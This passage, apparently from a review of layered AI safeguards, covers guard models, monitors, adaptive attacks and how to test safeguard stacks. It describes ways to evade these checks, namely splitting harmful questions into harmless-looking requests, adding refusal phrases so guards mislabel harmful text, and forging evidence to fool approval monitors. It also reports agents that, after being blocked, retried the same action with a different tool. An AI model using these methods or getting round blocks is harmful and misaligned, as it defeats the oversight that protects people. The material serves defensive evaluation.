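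Better training can extend safety further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting training examples in planned stages made a model suppress unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. But a longer harmful opening may still get past such training. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested openings of up to 2,500 tokens in *Any-Depth Alignment*. After 100 tokens of harmful text, Claude Sonnet 4 refused to continue in fewer than 25% of cases. After 500 tokens, Gemma 2 refused at most 1.3% of the time on any of four test sets, while a version trained to refuse mid-answer refused 47% to 61% of the time.

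Two guard models flagged between 91% and 99.6% of the same harmful text. They don't share this weakness because they classify text that is already written instead of generating the next word. However, the harmful text was undisguised, and nobody had adapted it to evade the guards.

Zhang and colleagues periodically inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and used a probe to read the protected model's activations there. The probe caught nearly all of the harmful output, so the activations still distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones even as the model went on writing the harmful ones. The probe used the same model whose refusals had failed, so a different model isn't necessary to escape this problem. It helps to have something other than the model's choice of next token decide whether the answer continues.

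### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Many guard models, monitors and judges are themselves language models, so a developer might buy them from different companies to avoid shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. On multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On a larger dataset, with 349 models and more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

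Models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, by 2 percentage points in the smaller collection and 7 in the larger. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 points in the larger one. But more accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. It also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, so a monitor may be too lenient towards a model like itself.

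These agreement rates can't go directly into the formula for joint failure. They measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but two filters that both miss an attack always give the same wrong answer, "allow". The useful figure for a stack is how often all its models are wrong at once.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same mathematics problem. This happened on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. Chen's estimate of this rate from the correlations between pairs of models was only 2.1% to 2.3%. The measured rate is imprecise because it comes from only 17 shared failures, and its 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

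Correlations between pairs of layers don't determine how often three or more layers fail together. Suppose there are four equally common types of attack. One type beats all three layers of a stack, and each of the others beats a different single layer. Each layer then fails on 50% of attacks and each pair fails together on 25%, the same rates expected if the layers were independent. But all three fail together on 25% of attacks, twice the 12.5% expected under independence. If instead one type beats no layer and each of the others beats a different pair, the rates for single layers and pairs are the same, but no attack beats all three.

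Changing provider reduced the correlation between models' errors only modestly in Chen's data. In a smaller test with 15 models, the average correlation was 0.53 for models from the same family and 0.46 for models from different families. On a harder set of questions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

The rule for combining models also affects how much their shared errors matter. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. A majority can outvote the one model that is right, whereas under a veto rule a single correct warning is enough to block an attack, though false refusals also increase.

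### Shared training data, policies and evidence

Guard models trained on data with the same flaw can share a blind spot. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined WildGuard's training data and found 10,651 refusals among the responses to harmful prompts, all labelled "harmless". The data for GuardReasoner had nearly the same pattern. A guard trained on such examples can learn to treat the wording of a refusal as a sign that the whole response is safe, even when it also contains harmful material.

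Feng and colleagues added a short refusal phrase to otherwise unchanged harmful responses and counted how often a guard switched its label from "harmful" to "harmless". When the phrase came at the start, at least one of three phrases switched WildGuard's label on 37.7% of harmful responses. The rates for two sizes of GuardReasoner were 21.7% and 16.0%. Two guards trained on data with more varied safe responses switched on only 5.6% and 4.9%, close to their rates for unrelated phrases.

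Llama Guard 3, whose training data is secret, also had the weakness. All three output guards in one of Luo and Han's stacks came from the affected families, so the third guard may have added less diversity than its separate name suggests. Feng and colleagues didn't test whether all three misclassify the same responses, but their results suggest that different training data can help even when every layer is a guard model.

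Using different data for each layer won't help if every layer enforces the same incomplete policy. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that in software, using models from several vendors restores some independence for faults that the specification covers, but not for gaps in the specification itself. The same should hold for safety layers. If a developer uses one list of forbidden subjects for refusal training, input filters and output filters, a dangerous subject missing from the list may get past all three. Making a filter more accurate could even make it follow the incomplete policy more closely.

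Layers may also rely on the same evidence. Suppose an agent proposes to pay an invoice, and three AI monitors have to approve it. If all three read the same forged email, they may all approve the payment, even if different companies made them. If one instead reads the paying company's supplier records and another checks the supplier's website, the forged email can mislead only the third.

Zanolini (2026) tested this in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* with twelve small models, pairing each of four model families with each of three sources. Every attack that reliably got monitors to approve a fraudulent payment affected only those reading the same source. Larger models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, showed the same pattern. Requiring approval from monitors reading at least two different sources was as safe as the best vote-counting rule and blocked fewer legitimate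 payments (0.9% versus 7.4%).

Independent sources didn't solve the opposite problem, in which an attack causes monitors to block a legitimate payment. In the worst case, only the models reading one source still approved the payment, so no rule for combining the twelve models' decisions could be both safe and reliable. Adding a fixed program that compares payment details made such a rule possible again for the attacks Zanolini had measured, because persuasive text doesn't affect the program.

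Yang's comparison of hand-written rules with AI judges supports the same conclusion. When referrals to a human were counted as misses, any two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, while the rules plus one judge were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. Yang couldn't tell how much of the overlap between judges came from some cases being hard for any judge, as estimates ranged from 32% to 62% depending on the method. By contrast, difficulty explained most of the correlation that Alotaibi and Ahmed measured on Vicuna.

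Zanolini's approach needs records that the attacker doesn't control. A company can check a bank account number against its own files, but it usually has no independent record of why someone wants to know how to purify a chemical.

### Harm split across harmless requests

Some harmful aims consist of steps that are harmless on their own. A person applying for remote jobs under a false identity might ask for help with a cover letter one day and with interview questions the next. Honest applicants make the same requests. Refusal training, input filters, output filters and probes can all handle each exchange correctly and still miss the fraud, because none of them has access to the fact that the identity is false.

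In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much it helps an attacker to split a harmful question into requests that look harmless. They wrote 50 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology that safety-trained models usually refused and weaker models usually got wrong. They then had a weak model split each question this way, send the requests to a stronger model and combine the answers. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly.

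| Stronger model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Split into harmless-looking requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |

GPT-5 resisted jailbreaks much better than the older models did, but splitting the questions still worked about half the time. Improving a model's resistance to jailbreaks may therefore do little against this method. The scores don't measure practical danger, because they include some lucky guesses and because answering a multiple-choice question is far from carrying out a biological attack.

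Brown and colleagues found promise in monitors that keep each user's history, but these work only if the service can tell which requests belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* proves this limit by comparing two cases. Suppose three accounts each ask for a different piece of information. They could belong to three unconnected people, or to one person who combines the answers elsewhere. If the service's records are identical in both cases, any monitor that relies on those records must treat them the same way, however intelligent it is.

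A better model or more training data therefore can't solve the problem alone. The service needs new information, such as reliable proof of identity, or some control over how people use the answers. Data filtering might help where the missing pieces are specialised knowledge that the model never learned, but it won't help with cover letters.

### Can a filter with less computing power catch everything?

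In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that a filter that runs much faster than the model it protects can miss some harmful prompts, however it is designed. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there could be a model and a set of harmful prompts that no such filter can tell apart from the harmless ones.

The proof uses *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to create but take a set amount of time to solve. In the standard version, the solver has to calculate

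r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two large prime numbers and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The only known way to do this without knowing the primes is to square r again and again, t times in a row. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so extra processors don't help.

The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. With n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, a solver squares ten times and gets 16. The maker divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, keeps the remainder of 4, and gets 2⁴ = 16. When t is large, the shortcut takes far less work than the repeated squaring.

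In the theorem, a prompt that looks ordinary hides a harmful request that can be read by solving a puzzle. The model has enough time to solve it and follow the request, but the filter doesn't, and without the solution the filter can't even detect that the prompt contains a puzzle.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles are as hard to solve as cryptographers believe.
- The filter runs much faster than the model.
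- The filter can't read the model's weights or activations while it is in use.
- The model recognises such puzzles, solves them and obeys what it finds.

Ball and colleagues build a model to satisfy the last assumption and acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived. The theorem therefore shows that no prompt filter is guaranteed to work for every possible model, but it doesn't show that today's commercial models have this weakness. A milder gap exists in practice, since Claude Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that a smaller model couldn't.

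Ball and colleagues also prove a result for output filters that holds even if the filter uses more computing power than the model. The result assumes that harm depends on something neither the filter nor the model can check. That might be true of a complicated business plan whose effects nobody can foresee, but a readable recipe for a dangerous chemical is much easier to judge. They accept that output filtering is simple when harm is easy to recognise.

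The paper concludes that an AI system's intelligence "cannot be separated from its judgment", so filters outside the model can't guarantee safety. But its theorem about prompts doesn't rule out layers that don't share the filter's limits. A probe could read the activations after the model has uncovered the hidden request, and a well-trained model could refuse it then. Offline detection could spend longer on a suspicious prompt than the model did. A permission check outside the model could still block a forbidden action.

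## How should the combined effect of a stack be tested?

Because no filter is guaranteed to work, developers have to test a stack by comparing it with versions that lack some of its layers, while keeping everything else the same.

### Setting the terms of the test

The tester first writes down the threat: who the attacker is, what they want, how many attempts they get and what they learn from each one. Lee and colleagues offer two settings in their simulated nuclear control room. In the standard setting, the attacker learns whether a layer blocked the message and, if so, which one. In the stronger setting, the attacker also receives the full state of the plant and the guardrails' reasons. A stack might block attacks in the first setting but fail in the second, so a success rate means little unless the tester states which setting applied.

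Lee and colleagues also separately record the unsafe actions that the agents take when nobody is attacking. Without that baseline, a tester could blame the attacker for a mistake the agents would have made anyway.

The tester then keeps the model version, its settings, the harmful requests and the rule for scoring answers the same for every version of the system. Otherwise, a difference in the results might come from one of these rather than from the layers.

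The developer also sets a limit on false refusals, counting both borderline and everyday requests. If the limit is 1%, the developer should compare a stack with a 1% false refusal rate to the best single filter set to the same rate.

### A worked example with two layers

Suppose a tester runs the same attacks on four versions of a system.

| Layers in place | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
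| A | 0.30 |
| B | 0.20 |
| A and B | 0.15 |

The corrected independence prediction, which counts the model's own refusals only once, is 0.30 × 0.20 / 0.60 = 0.10. The measured 0.15 is higher than that but lower than the 0.20 for B alone, so the layers overlap. Layer A stops half of the attacks that beat the undefended model, but only a quarter of those that also get past B.

If the rate with both layers were 0.25, they would interfere, because the developer could lower it to 0.20 by removing A.

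A lowers the rate by 0.30 and B lowers it by 0.40, so adding their effects would take the rate from 0.60 to −0.10, which is impossible. The sum counts twice the attacks that both layers stop. A standard analysis that adds effects on the raw rates has the same problem, and would show an interaction even between independent layers. The tester can avoid this by analysing the logarithms of the rates, or by dividing the measured rate by the rate predicted for independent layers. Here that ratio is 0.15 / 0.10 = 1.5, and independent layers would give 1.

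### Which combinations should the tester run?

Each layer can be on or off, so k layers have 2ᵏ combinations, which is 4 for two layers, 128 for seven and 1,024 for ten. A full factorial test runs them all, which soon becomes impractical if each combination needs its own adaptive attack. At about 720 prompts per search, as in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, 300 searches against each of 128 combinations would take about 28 million prompts.

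A cheaper plan needs only 2k + 2 versions of the system, or 16 for seven layers:

1. the undefended model
2. each layer alone
3. the full stack
4. the full stack with each layer removed in turn, known as a *leave-one-out* test.

Testing each layer alone shows what it can do, and leave-one-out tests show what the full stack would lose without it. If two layers stop exactly the same attacks, removing either one changes nothing, so a tester who ran only leave-one-out tests might discard both.

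Even this plan can miss an interaction that other layers mask. Suppose two layers are harmless alone but together weaken the model's refusals, and either of two output filters would catch the resulting harmful answers. Every leave-one-out test keeps at least one filter, so none reveals the problem. The tester should therefore also test pairs of layers that seem likely to interact, without the rest of the stack, especially two layers that both alter the model's answers, such as Alotaibi and Ahmed's priming prompt and voting layer.

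If the attacks are static, layers that only block don't need a separate run for each combination. The tester can let the model answer every prompt, record what each filter would have decided, and work out afterwards what any combination would have stopped. Only the altering layers need separate runs, one set for each combination of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack has five blocking layers and two altering ones, so four sets of runs would cover all 128 combinations. This method fails if an attacker adapts the prompts to each combination, or if an agent tries something else after a block.

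#### What a partial design leaves open

*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) tested four simulated applications with 17 probes covering five of the ten risks on a list from OWASP, a software security organisation. One application had no defences, one had a filter for known jailbreak phrases, and one had usage limits. The fourth had both, plus a login check on tools and a filter for leaked credentials. The probes produced 40 signs of vulnerability in the undefended application, 25 with the phrase filter, 6 with the usage limits and none with all the defences.

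Maiorano acknowledges that this design can't separate interactions from the defences' individual effects, and that doing so would require testing all 2ᵏ combinations of the k defences. No version combined only the phrase filter and the usage limits, so the results don't show how those two work together.

The usage limits also seemed to stop every jailbreak, although they don't check a prompt's content. The probes all came from one address, and once they exceeded five requests a second, the limit rejected the requests that followed. In another test with more prompts, the usage limits blocked at least 98% when Maiorano sent the prompts quickly and none at a slow pace.

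Maiorano also tested the complete set of defences in front of a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. This version blocked 10% of the prompts, the same as the phrase filter alone. The equal rates suggest that Gemini's own training added nothing, though Maiorano did not test Gemini without a filter. The test also counted a response as blocked only if it contained a stock refusal phrase or an error code, so it may have missed refusals worded differently.

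For larger stacks, Maiorano suggests a *fractional factorial*, which runs a balanced selection of the combinations. With three layers, a tester might run A alone, B alone, C alone and all three together, then estimate A's effect by comparing the two runs that include A with the two that don't. But B and C are both on or both off in the runs with A, while exactly one of them is on in the runs without it. If B and C interact, the effect of their interaction is therefore mixed into the estimate for A. Fractional designs need fewer runs because the tester assumes that some interactions are negligible, which is risky when the aim is to find interactions.

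### Attacking the assembled system

Static attacks make it easy to compare versions of a system, but they can make every version look much safer than it is. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran adaptive attacks on twelve published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

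Their attacks all follow the same cycle: propose some prompts, score the results, keep the most promising and revise them. This was done either by a program or by people, including more than 500 who entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes. Two defences that add text to the prompt, one of them the sandwich method, let through as few as 1% of static injection attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. For a model trained to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Circuit breakers stopped none of the adaptive jailbreaks, and the most resistant of four injection detectors let through 71% of the attacks.

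Such differences can greatly change the forecast for a stack. If three independent layers each let through 1% of the attacks that beat the undefended model, together they let through one in a million. If each lets through 95%, together they let through 86%.

Nasr and colleagues say that stacking more detectors doesn't solve the problem, and that their attacks got past combined guardrails too. However, each of their twelve main results covers one defence, so the results don't show how much a combination adds. The researchers gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether an attacker could break each defence at all, not how long it would take.

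An adaptive test of a stack has to let the attack respond to all the layers at once. Alotaibi and Ahmed's search rejected any candidate prompt that the filters would have blocked in deployment. When a layer altered the model's answers, the search scored prompts by their effect on the altered system.

The tester should allow the same number of attack attempts against every version of the system, or the comparison will partly measure the attacker's effort. If a search for attacks finds none that beat the full stack, it is hard to tell whether the stack is strong or the search is weak. To help distinguish the two, the tester can start with a version that the search does beat and restore the layers one at a time.

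The tester also needs several kinds of attack, including at least one that involves people, with a separate result for each. On a selection of Nasr and colleagues' scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors together beat every scenario. Although this compares hundreds of people with one program, it means that a failed automated search is weak evidence of security.

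### How many attacks are enough?

In the two-layer example, the stack's attack success rate was 0.15 and the predicted rate was 0.10. With 100 separate attacks on each version, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. With 300, the evidence for a real gap would be borderline, and with 1,000 it would be strong.

A paired comparison needs fewer attacks. The tester sends the same prompts to two versions and looks at the ones whose result changes. Suppose 60 of 300 prompts succeed against B alone and 45 succeed against A and B together. If these were separate sets of prompts, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 11% of the time. If they were the same prompts, with 20 succeeding only against B and 5 succeeding only against the pair, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 0.4% of the time.

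The shared prompts can still favour one version. Lee and colleagues note that some of their recorded attacks came from sessions against a single model, so the collection may target that model's weaknesses. A fairer collection would include attacks developed against each version.

Repeating a test shows how much its results vary by chance. Xu and colleagues point out that an attack with a high success rate in one test may not work consistently. An agent may also refuse a request on one run and comply on the next, even when the model receives exactly the same text, as happened in Han (2026), *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*. But repeating a test is no substitute for trying more attacks. Maiorano ran each simulated application ten times and got identical counts every time, so the extra runs gave no information about how the defences would handle new probes.

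#### When nothing gets through

If an attack's true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 trials, this chance is 5% when p is about 1%. A tester who sees no breach in 300 trials therefore can't rule out a rate of 1%, and at that rate an attacker who tried 300 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. In general, after n trials with no successes, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3/n.

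This works only if the trials are independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack on Llama-2 stopped all 300 attacks, but these were three runs of each of 100 harmful requests. If the three runs of a request always gave the same result, the test would count as only 100 trials, and the upper limit would be about 3%.

#### When the grader is wrong

Grading errors matter most when successful attacks are rare. Suppose an automated grader misses 10% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 2% of failed ones as successes. If the true success rate is 15%, the measured rate is 15.2%, because the two errors almost cancel out. If the true rate is 0.1%, the measured rate is 2.1%, and nearly all of the apparent successes are grading mistakes. So when a strong stack seems to fail a few times, a person should read every one of those answers.

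An adaptive attack can make grading errors worse, because the search keeps whatever the grader scores highly, even when the score is wrong. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, an automated attacker raised its score just by repeating a string many times, so the higher score didn't measure the strength of the defence. The researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand.

### Which layer stopped the attack?

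An attack success rate doesn't show which layer stopped the failed attacks. To find out, Han recorded everything that passed between several AI agents and the language models that ran them. An agent controlled by the attacker tried to get each of these agents to install a program that would leak files. Han tested 15 combinations of agent software and model, and sorted 900 attacks by outcome.

| Outcome | Share of attacks |
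|---|---|
| The model refused, or did only the harmless part of the task | 50.1% |
| The model began the harmful part, then stopped by itself | 13.8% |
| The model complied, but the agent software blocked the action | 9.1% |
| The attack succeeded | 27.0% |

The 9.1% figure understates how effective the agent software was, because the software could only block attacks that the model had complied with. It stopped 82 of the 325 attacks that the model fully complied with, or about a quarter.

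These records can also reveal a weakness that a low attack success rate hides. In one set of 20 attacks, the model Kimi K2.7 Code never refused outright, yet no attack succeeded when it ran inside the agent software OpenClaw. Han attributes this to OpenClaw's own checks. When the model ran inside Claude Code, every attack succeeded. A developer who saw only the zero attack success rate in OpenClaw might wrongly credit the model.

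The layer that stopped an attack may not be the only one that could have stopped it. If the model refuses, the tester can't tell from the log whether the agent software would have blocked the action anyway, so counting blocks overstates the contribution of the layers that act first. To find out how much protection the system would lose without a layer, the tester still needs a leave-one-out test or a record of what every filter would have decided.

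Han ran a test of this kind on Hermes, agent software that labels messages from other agents as untrusted. For one model and one attack, Han replaced this label with neutral wording, and successful attacks rose from 0 to 12 out of 20. The warning clearly mattered in this case, but its typical effect is probably smaller, because Han chose the model and attack on which Hermes had most outperformed the other agents.

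The log has to cover the whole run, because a blocked model may get around the block. In Han's tests, blocked models often tried to do the same thing with a different tool. A tester who stopped reading at the first block would record some successful attacks as failures.

Classifying these long records is a source of error too. Han had an AI judge classify each attack twice and passed 94 of the 900 to a person, because the two results differed or the judge couldn't decide. The two rounds agreed on 89.6% of attacks. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, which *Cohen's kappa* corrects for:

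kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa was 0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, which here was about a third of the attacks. A judge can make the same mistake twice, so this measures consistency, not accuracy. Han therefore also compared the judge's labels with human labels on 90 attacks, and about 94% matched.

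### What do evaluators recommend?

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The evidence can come from attacks on the complete set of safeguards or on individual ones. The institute also wants outsiders to gather some of the evidence or review it.

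According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), testing single layers makes it easier to find the source of a weakness, while testing the combination can reveal problems that arise even though every part works alone. The report also mentions comparing the protected system's risk with that of a system without safeguards. It doesn't recommend leave-one-out tests, so a developer could follow its advice without noticing that one layer makes the others worse.

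Both the Forum and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, suggest giving testers advantages that a real attacker might lack, such as knowing exactly how the safeguards work or facing looser thresholds. This helps make up for the extra time and effort a determined attacker might spend. The DeepMind paper also recommends keeping the testers separate from the people who built the safeguards, so the two groups are less likely to share blind spots.

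Some layers, such as account bans, are hard to test together with the rest. If a company keeps banning its testers' accounts, the testers spend less time looking for weaknesses and the results become erratic. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes a way to test such layers separately and combine the results. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the details. The main group of testers faces every safeguard except bans, but learns when the system would have banned them. A second group measures how long it takes to get round a ban.

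Suppose a tester needs 20 hours to get a set of dangerous answers, and the system would have banned them four times. If each ban delays an attacker by five hours, the combined estimate is 40 hours. Adding up time suits a layer that slows attackers down, but success rates should be multiplied when a layer blocks individual attempts. The estimate could be wrong if real bans also changed an attacker's methods. Clymer and colleagues keep a penalty for bans in the main test, so that testers still have a reason to avoid them.

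They then convert the estimated time into a level of risk, using surveys of experts about how long attackers would be willing to spend. This is more useful than an attack success rate alone to a company deciding whether to release a model, but it depends heavily on the experts' guesses.

GovAI, a research organisation, says that current evaluations concentrate on the model itself and leave out some parts of the stack, such as access controls and monitoring after release. Its *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends judging safeguards separately for each major way a company offers a model, because different customers may get different safeguards. It also recommends that companies publish how often their systems refuse harmless prompts.

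### What should developers test again after a change?

A change to one part of a system can invalidate results for other parts, but the developer doesn't always have to start again.

| What changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The protected model | Everything, beginning with the undefended model; probes may also need retraining |
| A layer that alters answers | That layer, every layer that acts after it, and the full stack |
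| A layer that only blocks, or its threshold | That layer on saved prompts and answers, then the full stack under adaptive attack |
| Usage limits, tools or permissions | The full stack, including risks that the change doesn't seem to affect |
| A new kind of attack | The full stack and the leave-one-out versions |

Each of the first four changes also calls for another check of false refusals.

A new model requires the most testing because the control-room results for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 suggest that a layer's benefit depends on the model it is used with.

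Changes to usage limits can affect safety even when they seem unrelated to it. In Maiorano's tests, the rate limit happened to interrupt probes that would otherwise have extracted sensitive information. A company that raised such a limit for paying customers could expose a leak it didn't know about.

Even if the system stays the same, attackers will keep finding new methods. Clymer and colleagues want developers to keep testing after release, for example by paying outsiders to report jailbreaks and by watching for methods that circulate on social media and black markets. They also want developers to forecast risk far enough ahead to leave time for repairs. In their example, a developer that needs a month to fix a weakness has to act when the risk forecast for the coming month approaches the limit.
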